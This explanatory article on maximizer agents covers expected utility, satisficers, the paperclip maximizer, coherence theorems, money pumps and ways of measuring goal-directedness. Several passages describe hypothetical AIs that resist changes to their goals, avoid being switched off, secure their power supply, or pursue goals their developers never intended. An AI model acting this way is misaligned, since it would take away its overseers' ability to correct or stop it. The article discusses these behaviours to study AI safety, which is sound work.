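# Maximizer agents: what they are and why maximizing a value is a safety concern

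## What a maximizer is

A maximizer is an agent that tries to make some value as large as it can. "Value" here means a quantity, not a moral ideal. It could be the number of paperclips in a warehouse, a company's yearly profit, the number of an animal's offspring that survive, or a test score. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. It matters in AI safety because many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous assume that the AI is a maximizer.

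Computer scientists commonly define an agent broadly, as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) count people, robots and programs as agents. They even include a clock, as a degenerate case that moves its hands but perceives nothing. They treat the concept as a tool for analyzing systems, not as a strict division of the world into agents and non-agents.

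### Choosing by the average

An agent seldom knows exactly what its action will lead to. Decision theorists therefore separate the action from its possible outcomes, and describe what the agent wants with a utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To score an action, take every outcome it might lead to, multiply the utility of that outcome by its probability, and add up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it like this:

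$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

A maximizer chooses the action $A$ with the highest expected utility, $\sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$. Here $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

Suppose each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and an agent can take one of two actions. Action A yields 100 paperclips for certain. Action B has a 10% chance of yielding 2,000 and otherwise yields none.

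$$EU(A) = 1 \times 100 = 100$$

$$EU(B) = 0.1 \times 2{,}000 + 0.9 \times 0 = 200$$

The maximizer takes B, even though it will probably end up with nothing, because the rule compares only expected paperclips, and 200 is more than 100. This would look less odd if the choice were repeated. After seven rounds, an agent that always took B would have a 52% chance of at least one success, and a single success would put it far ahead of the 700 paperclips that A would have brought. Some defenders of the rule appeal to the long run in this way, but the rule also selects B when the choice comes only once.

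A satisficer is an agent that wants a certain amount of something, say at least 50 paperclips, and has no use for more. Action A gives it 50 for certain and action B only one time in ten, so it takes A. If its threshold were 500, it would gamble on B as the maximizer does, because A would have no chance of satisfying it, so it is not simply more cautious than the maximizer. The two differ in whether they value paperclips beyond the threshold. If a third action yielded a million paperclips for certain, the maximizer would switch to it, while the satisficer that wanted 50 would have no reason to prefer it to A. That satisficer can also be described as maximizing its chance of reaching 50, and almost any behavior can be redescribed in a similar way, which is a difficulty for the definition of a maximizer.

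Utility need not be proportional to the number of paperclips. An agent might value each further paperclip less than the last, so that its utility is, for example, the square root of the number it gets. Action A then scores 10 and action B about 4.5, so the agent takes the safe 100. It is still a strict maximizer, but of a different value. Daniel Bernoulli made the same point about money in 1738. A lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats is worth 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 for it and a pauper could not, because the ducats at stake matter far more to the pauper.

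A utility function therefore has to contain more than an order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Suppose staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The best action therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, changes only the scale and never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

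### What the definition leaves open

The word "maximizer" describes how an agent pursues its goals without specifying what they are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agents maximize expected utility, and points out that this assumption fits any ranking of final outcomes. A maximizer therefore need not be selfish or greedy. An agent that does whatever it expects will save the most children from malaria is a maximizer in the same sense as one that does whatever it expects will make its owner richest.

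A maximizer can be bad at maximizing. It picks the action that looks best given its beliefs, which may be wrong. If action B had a 1% chance of success but the agent believed it was 10%, the agent would choose B and get 20 paperclips on average when it could have had 100, but it would still be a maximizer. Similarly, Russell and Norvig define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it expects to score highest, given the evidence it has. They give the example of a man who acts rationally when he crosses an empty street to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls off an airliner and kills him.

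An agent may also overlook options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set it considers, and noted that a rule of choice can apply to either. *Ideal agent*, a page by the agent-theory group Dovetail, allows for agents that are ideal only within a limit, such as a fixed amount of computing time or a simplified picture of the world. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a real case, a method for planning a factory's production when demand is uncertain. The full problem was too hard to compute, so Simon and his co-workers assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which made the exact optimum easy to find. The method therefore maximizes within the model, but gives at best a satisfactory answer for the actual factory.

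The definition also leaves open how far the value reaches in time and space. Russell and Norvig discuss how to score a cleaning robot. Counting the dirt it removes in the first hour favors a robot that starts fast and then idles, while counting the dirt over a whole shift favors one that works steadily. An agent that cares only about the paperclips in one warehouse on Friday evening places no value on what happens on Saturday or in the next town. The utility function in Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia written mainly by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reaches much further. It multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. By that measure, ten paperclips that last a century are worth ten times as much as a hundred that last a year, and a paperclip in another galaxy counts as much as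 one on Earth.

These differences matter a lot for safety. The definition covers both a weak maximizer whose value counts only what happens before Friday evening and a very capable one whose value counts everything in the universe, but hardly anyone worries about the first.

### The paperclip maximizer

Yudkowsky's entry describes the field's standard illustration, a hypothetical AI that always prefers the action it expects to lead to more paperclips. The best-known early version is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to alter that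 goal. He wrote that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would then start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom did not use the word "maximizer", and he may not have had the idea first. In a mailing list post in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to making paperclips.

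*Squiggle Maximizer*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips don't arouse strong feelings, as curing cancer or winning a war would. The example is meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal does not make a maximizer safe. A human manager with orders to make paperclips would stop when the warehouse was full or the customers had gone. Under Yudkowsky's utility function, the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, provided it lasts as long, and no number of them is ever enough. The function gives no value to people, forests or cities, which matter to the maximizer only as obstacles or material.

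The wiki entry draws two general lessons from this. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that great intelligence can go with almost any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as getting raw materials and avoiding being switched off. Both claims need their own arguments, since a thought experiment can make them vivid but isn't evidence about what anyone will build.

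Accounts also differ on what goes wrong in the story. In Bostrom's version, the programmers get the goal wrong. Multicore and colleagues report that Yudkowsky has since said he had a different failure in mind, in which humans give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. This AI is never told to make paperclips but ends up valuing a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble one, which is why the entry's title uses the word "squiggle". According to the Arbital page, people who warn that an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" often mean only that it will maximize something not quite in line with what humans want, with results just as worthless to us.

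### The economists' maximizer

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, coined the word "maximize" long before maximizing became a safety concern. By the later nineteenth century, economists had built a science around it. Jevons wrote in *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". Later economists kept the idea of maximizing but mostly dropped pleasure, and utility became a measure of what a person prefers, whatever the reason. The "economic man" whom Simon set out to revise in 1955 knows his options, has stable preferences, and calculates which choice will take him as high as he can get on his own scale of preferences. Economists usually assumed that firms maximize profit.

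Economists can use expected utility theory, which models people as maximizers, as a standard for how people ought to choose, a description of how they do choose, or a way to predict their choices without claiming that they actually multiply utilities by probabilities. Simon thought economists had relied too heavily on this last use as an excuse, since they could observe how businesses make decisions. All of these uses applied the maximizer to people and firms that already existed, but in AI it became something that engineers might build.

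### Reward, and two claims to keep apart

Engineers already use numbers of this kind. In reinforcement learning, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the dominant technique for training AI agents, a reward function gives what the system does a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

A system trained in this way may or may not want reward. Some designs are reward maximizers by definition, meaning that their own aim is to receive reward. One example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives its reward as part of what it observes and picks its actions to get as much of it as possible, but it is impossible to run on any computer. A trained system's goals are harder to determine, because the reward belongs to the training process and the system's own goals may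 be different. A student whose teachers have graded her essays for years may come to care about grades, about essays, or about neither. Nobody yet has a theory that can predict an agent's effective utility function from the way it was trained. According to *Math for AI safety*, such a theory would be an important advance.

Arguments about maximizers and AI usually contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a particular system is or will be a maximizer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed this of advanced AI, and have often treated the whole problem of making AI safe as one of giving a maximizer the right utility function. The paper questions this assumption, arguing that exact maximization of expected utility is computationally out of reach and tells us little about the AI systems people actually make.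 Whether the claim is true also depends on what "maximizer" means. Dovetail reserves "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction, which is a stronger condition than behaving as if it did.

The second claim is that being a maximizer makes a system dangerous. This could be true even if no existing system maximizes anything, and it could be true of some maximizers but not others. For example, a program that maximizes its chance of winning at chess threatens nobody, however well it plays, if its only actions are legal moves. A system that maximizes nothing can still do great harm, so showing that an AI is not a maximizer would not show that it is safe.

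## When a system counts as a maximizer

A short proof shows that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so everything is a maximizer in the loosest sense of the word. AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about what this implies and which stricter definition to use instead.

### Any behavior maximizes something

Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* proves that any agent can be rewritten as a maximizer. Dewey had hoped to find a pattern of behavior that all maximizers share, but concluded from this that there is none.

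The rewriting starts from some agent A, which could be a chess champion or a program that types the same letter forever. A's policy is the rule that gives its next action for every possible history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n = A(h_{<n}) \text{ at every step } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

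Here $h$ is the complete history, $a_n$ is the action at step $n$, and $h_{<n}$ is everything that happened before that step. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. A maximizer with this utility function can get a 1 only by copying A at every step, so it behaves exactly as A does.

In 2018, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that acting like a maximizer of some utility function rules out no behavior. He was replying to the argument that a superintelligent AI would have consistent preferences, would therefore act like an expected utility maximizer, and would therefore be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his reply with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature threatens nobody, yet it perfectly maximizes a utility function that returns 1 if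 it does whatever it in fact does in each situation.

Shah's version gives the agent one unit for each step at which it follows its policy. This works if the agent runs forever, as Shah assumed, but not if its run can end. Suppose a robot's policy is to walk off a ledge at step 3, which would destroy it. A robot that follows the policy gets 3 units. Over ten steps, a robot that stops at the edge at step 3 but follows the policy at the other nine steps gets 9 units, so the robot that deviated scores higher. Dewey's all-or-nothing rule avoids the problem because an agent that deviates even once gets nothing.

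*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a more general result. Suppose a theorist attributes to a system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, then asks whether its behavior is the best way to reach that goal given those beliefs. Every system has at least one interpretation under which it is, though that interpretation may be trivial. Such an interpretation can single out the system's exact behavior only if the system is deterministic. If a robot that flips a coin between left and right is acting optimally for some goal, then a robot with unlimited memory that always went left would do just as well, so the goal cannot explain why the first robot flips a coin.

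### Replies to the construction

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig objects that maximizing is an activity, in which a process starts with a function and searches for its highest point without knowing in advance where that point is. Dewey's construction starts with the agent's choice and then defines a function that peaks at that choice. Heitzig accepts that such an agent is functionally equivalent to a maximizer but denies that this makes it one. The same objection applies to a trained AI system. Someone may well find a reward function for which its behavior is optimal, even though the process that produced that behavior was never a search for high reward.

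This matters because people have seen how a system acts in only some situations and want to predict what it will do in the rest. If they knew what it did in every situation, they could judge its harm from that alone, since two programs that always act identically do the same harm. Dewey's function can't help them predict, because they would have to work out what A would do before they could tell which action earns the 1. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, compares using such a function to blaming events on a witch down the street, a theory that fits anything after the fact.

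Other critics want to limit which utility functions count. Because Dewey's function depends on the agent's actions, they would allow only functions of the state of the world, with no record of how that state came about. Calling a system a maximizer would then rule out some behavior. Suppose a robot carries a box to the right wall whenever it finds the box at the left wall, and back to the left whenever it finds the box at the right. No function of the box's final position can account for both moves, because it would have to rank right above left and also left above right.

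The remedy still leaves a loophole, because the robot might be indifferent between all states. A function that gives every state the same number makes all actions tie for best, so any behavior maximizes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a classical result about inferring rewards from behavior. The remedy also excludes values that people hold. A runner who wants to win without cheating cares about how she won her medal, and the state of the medal on her shelf doesn't show that. Shah responded by asking why an AI's preferences should be about states of the world at all. There may be good reasons to expect this, such as people wanting AI systems that get results. But then those reasons support the worry, and the mathematics of utility adds little to them.

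The reply to Shah proposes that a system's behavior is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model the system as an expected utility maximizer. In a version that depends less on who is predicting, the behavior is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it uses such a model. To predict a twitching robot, a program need only print "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and then picked the twitch that maximizes Dewey's function would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, modeling it as a maximizer is more useful. Someone could work through its source code by hand to get its next move, but it is much quicker to ask which move would help it win.

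Shah thought this was a fair account of what people mean by a goal but a poor argument for danger. Many people can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet laptops aren't dangerous. The reply was that a mouse also has goals and is harmless, so the danger must grow with the power of the optimizer in the best model. A commenter on *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* raised a practical difficulty that seems more serious. To find out whether a maximizer model predicts an AI best, someone would have to work out what the AI would do, and they could then check directly whether it would deceive people.

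### The intentional stance

The link between goals and prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behavior. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the system is made of. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without opening it. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

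*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much more useful for a game-playing computer, such as the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

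Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation that starts with even odds that a system is an "agent" or a "device" and uses Bayes' rule to update them based on the system's behavior. In their test, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the balloons, and it mostly takes the best step toward it. If it is a device, it mostly follows one of about 280 trillion possible fixed tables, which determines its next move from its last move and the square in front of it. Based on its path, the triangle came out as more likely an agent in some cases and more likely a device in others. A triangle that rarely changed its goal could still count as an agent.

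*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried this only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions a more basic assumption of the calculation, that agents and non-agents are two well-defined classes, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that the answer always depends on choices the observer makes, such as where the system ends and its surroundings begin, or which goals count as meaningful. For example, they note that by a loose enough standard, a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

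### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

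A model of a cheese-seeking mouse has to allow for mice that sometimes get it wrong. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behavior that achieves it, which is where the "maximum entropy" in the name comes from. For a single choice, this gives the formula

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

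where $\pi_\beta(d \mid s)$ is the predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of that action. The number $\beta$ stands for how reliably the system chooses well. At 0 it picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more often. The score uses whichever $\beta$ fits best:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

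The average is over the actions the system actually takes, and $n is the number of actions open to it. For this mouse, the best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which gives a move toward the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. For random guessing it is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

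This rules out the indifferent utility function, which predicts only random behavior and so gives every system a score of 0. A system also scores 0 on anything it cannot affect. Dewey's function is harder to exclude, because if the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward chosen variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leaving the actions out. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

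The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Suppose a room is equally likely to be slightly too cold or slightly too warm, and a thermostat controls the heater. With the heater on, a cold room becomes comfortable and a warm one becomes too hot. With it off, a warm room becomes comfortable and a cold one stays cold. A working thermostat always picks the setting that leads to comfort, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A broken thermostat that always heats scores 0 if the variable is comfort, but if the variable is temperature and hotter counts as better, it scores 0.69 and looks like a perfect maximizer of heat.

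MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent act more randomly. For an agent that played perfectly, the score fell as they enlarged the goal area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. These were small experiments, and the calculation may be intractable for large systems. It also requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. The score holds only for the conditions of the test. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the grid.

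### Three senses of the word

A thermostat can match a planning robot on a score like this, so telling them apart requires knowing something about where each came from and how it works inside. People use the word "maximizer" for facts about a system's score, its origin, or its inner workings, and often switch between these meanings without noticing, so it helps to have separate words for them. A commenter on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* complains of a similar confusion between being able to describe an agent's choices with a utility function and the agent's learning to predict its reward.

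A system can be described as a maximizer if some utility function fits its behavior. Some function fits any behavior, so we can't predict what a system will do from this description alone. But when a simple function fits well, as "get the cheese" fits the mouse, we can reasonably expect the mouse to go for the cheese tomorrow. That expectation depends on the function being simple and fixed in advance, which Dewey's function is not.

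A system is *selected* for a value if some process, such as reinforcement learning, kept or strengthened the versions of it that scored high on that value. One can expect such a system to do well in conditions like those it was selected in. In new conditions, it may keep doing what used to score well, even when that no longer works.

A system *searches* for a value if it represents the value in some form and compares possible actions by how much of it each would produce. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a robot taxi that scores each route by time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best total. If a bridge closes, the taxi will take the next best route, even if no bridge has ever closed before. Knowing that a system searches therefore helps us predict what it will do in untested situations. It also lets us predict that the system may find ways to increase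 the value that its designers never thought of. The quality of these predictions depends on how well we know the value, the system's model of the world and the actions it considers.

Selection for one value could produce a system that searches for another. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in a position paper that highly capable AI, if trained like today's best models, could learn goals its developers did not intend, represent them internally, and keep pursuing them outside the conditions of its training. Shah denies that being describable as a maximizer implies anything about goals, but he would expect goal-directed behavior most of the time from an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function, because a function that someone can write down explicitly has to be fairly simple.

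### A rock, a thermostat, a chess program and a twitching creature

| | Describable as a maximizer? | Selected for a value? | Searches for a value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock rolling downhill | Yes, but physics predicts it better | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, about as simply as by its rule | Not usually: engineers design the rule directly | No |
| Chess program | Yes, and this is often the easiest way to predict it | Yes, if training rewarded it for winning | Yes, if it looks ahead and compares moves |
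| Twitching creature | Yes, but only by a function made to fit | No | No |

A robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors is easy to confuse with one that tries to twitch as much as possible. Shah agrees that a very capable robot of the second kind would be dangerous, since it would have reason to protect its motors and secure its power supply. The random robot does neither. If it breaks down and stops moving, it has still maximized a utility function, namely one that assigned 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

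A thermostat does not search for ways to keep a room warm. If a window is open in winter, it will run the heater all night, because its rule connects a low reading only to the heater. A robot with arms that searched for ways to keep the room warm would shut the window. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that a thermostat merely reacts and has no inner workings with which to evaluate alternatives.

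Chess programs fall on both sides of this line. A classic program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and plays toward the best. If someone changed how the knight moves and gave the program the new rule, it would use the new moves at once, though its scoring of positions might be out of date. A network selected in training for winning, but which picks its moves without looking ahead, would probably keep playing as if the old rule held. Under the normal rules, a spectator might not be able to tell the two programs apart.

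Behavior also doesn't always show whether a system is searching. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* notes that outside constraints may keep a system from acting as it otherwise could. For example, a chess program with only one legal move will play it whether or not it searches. A trained network is even harder to classify, because it may have learned to look ahead without being programmed to. MacDermott and colleagues think the surest way to find out what such a system is pursuing would be to reverse engineer its learned algorithm, but in 2024 they judged that this kind of research was still at an early stage and that measures of behavior were more practical for the time being.

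## Whether capable agents have to be maximizers

Nobody can examine an AI system that doesn't exist yet. One well-known argument nevertheless predicts that any sufficiently capable AI will act like a maximizer, whoever builds it and however it works inside. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

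1. If an agent's preferences are not coherent, someone can lead it into a sure loss.
2. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. Therefore, capable agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

An agent has coherent preferences if they are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, so that it always acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. This describes only behavior, and could be true of an agent that never calculates a utility. An agent suffers a sure loss if, whatever happens by chance, it ends up worse off by its own standards than it could have been.

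### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how consistent preferences have to be. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of a car and a 70% chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four axioms:

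- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes a car at least as much as a motorcycle, and a motorcycle at least as much as a bicycle, then it likes a car at least as much as a bicycle.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing, then it would give up the bicycle for a high enough chance of the car, but not for a low enough one.
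- Independence: if the agent prefers a car to a bicycle, then it also prefers a coin toss between a car and a holiday to a coin toss between a bicycle and a holiday. The same goes for any other third prize and any other odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ that represents its preferences. *Math for AI safety* gives the result in this form:

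$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of outcomes, $L(\omega)$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$, and $L \succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. In words, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Conversely, if an agent breaks any of the axioms, no utility function can represent its preferences in this way.

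An example shows where the utility numbers come from. We can set the utility of a car at 1 and the utility of getting nothing at 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent likes some chance of a car exactly as much as a bicycle for certain. If that chance is 30%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. By the independence axiom, a 50% chance of a bicycle is then as good as a 15% chance of a car, so the agent prefers a 20% chance of a car to a 50% chance of a bicycle.

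Researchers can use the axioms to test whether preferences are consistent, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies them to language models. The theorem specifies which preferences are coherent, but it isn't about losses, trades or intelligence, and it gives no reason to expect an agent to have coherent preferences. The money pump argument is meant to give that reason.

### A money pump

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and ten dollars, and will pay a dollar to swap its fruit for one it prefers.

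| Swap | Fruit it now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 dollars |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 9 dollars |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 8 dollars |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 7 dollars |

The agent has lost three dollars, has the same fruit it began with, and would make the same trades again. No utility function fits its preferences, because the function would have to assign the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher one than the quince, and the quince a higher one than the apple.

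The philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that an agent could escape the money pump if it knew all three offers in advance and reasoned backward from the last one. If it had the pear, it would pay for the apple and finish with an apple and seven dollars. It would rather keep the quince and nine dollars, so it would refuse to swap the quince for the pear. It would therefore make only the first swap and end up with something it prefers to what it started with.

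Gustafsson closes this escape by moving the payment to the beginning. The trader first offers to go away for a dollar and leave the agent its apple. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap the apple for a pear at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, for a quince. The agent would accept the quince, so when it is offered the pear, it is really choosing between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. At the start, it is therefore choosing between a pear and an apple that costs it a dollar. It prefers the apple and pays, though it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of such offers can cost the agent more than a million dollars.

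Circular preferences are therefore a liability even for an agent that plans ahead. But an agent without circular preferences can still violate the axioms.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows the argument's first premise to be true, although AI safety researchers had been citing theorems in support of it for more than a decade. Some of these theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, aren't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are, but they cover only the losses of an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing the premise. Roughly, it shows that an agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and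 transitive.

Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions and that this one is still a theorem about coherence. Thornley accepted the theorem with its assumptions stated, so the dispute is mostly about whether capable agents will have complete preferences. This matters because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness.

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes this kind of gap from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function can represent this second case,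 because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that gaps like this are very common in ordinary life, though the standard theory counts them as irrational. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), showed that without completeness, which rules out such gaps, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities instead of just one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every expected utility in the set is higher for the first.

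Such agents can be money-pumped too. Suppose the agent has the egg, and a dealer offers the album for it. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent also has no preference between the album and an egg that costs it a dollar, so it may accept again, which would leave it with the egg and a dollar less than it started with.

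Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't require it to make these swaps. Suppose it remembers what it has turned down and never accepts anything worse. When it took the album, it turned down the egg. Paying a dollar to get the egg back is worse than having kept it, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg at that price to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

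Gustafsson rejects rules that take past choices into account. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach, so an egg it has already given up is irrelevant. Thornley replies that the argument about AI depends on predicting what capable systems will do, not on a standard of rationality. Thornley seems right about this, because a program can easily keep a list of what it has turned down and consult it.

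### Would an agent close its own gaps?

An agent might still have a reason to make its preferences complete. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. If it swaps only for toppings it prefers, it will refuse anchovy when it has mushroom, and refuse pepperoni when it has anchovy. It could do better by its own standards if it committed beforehand to accepting each of these swaps with some probability. With well-chosen probabilities, it would end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them and become maximizers.

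*Why Not Subagents?* lists several weaknesses in its own argument. For example, its agent never thinks ahead when it is offered a swap, yet it thinks ahead when it commits itself. Thornley objected in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. An agent that swaps only for what it prefers is easy to improve on. Suppose it has the egg and knows it can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it never makes the first swap and misses a free dollar.

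A better rule is to compare whole plans. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proposes that an agent discard every plan that is worse than another available plan and pick freely among the rest. In the egg example, the agent would discard the plan to keep the egg and finish with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. Petersen proves that if an agent has no circular preferences and follows a version of this rule, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the results of its actions.

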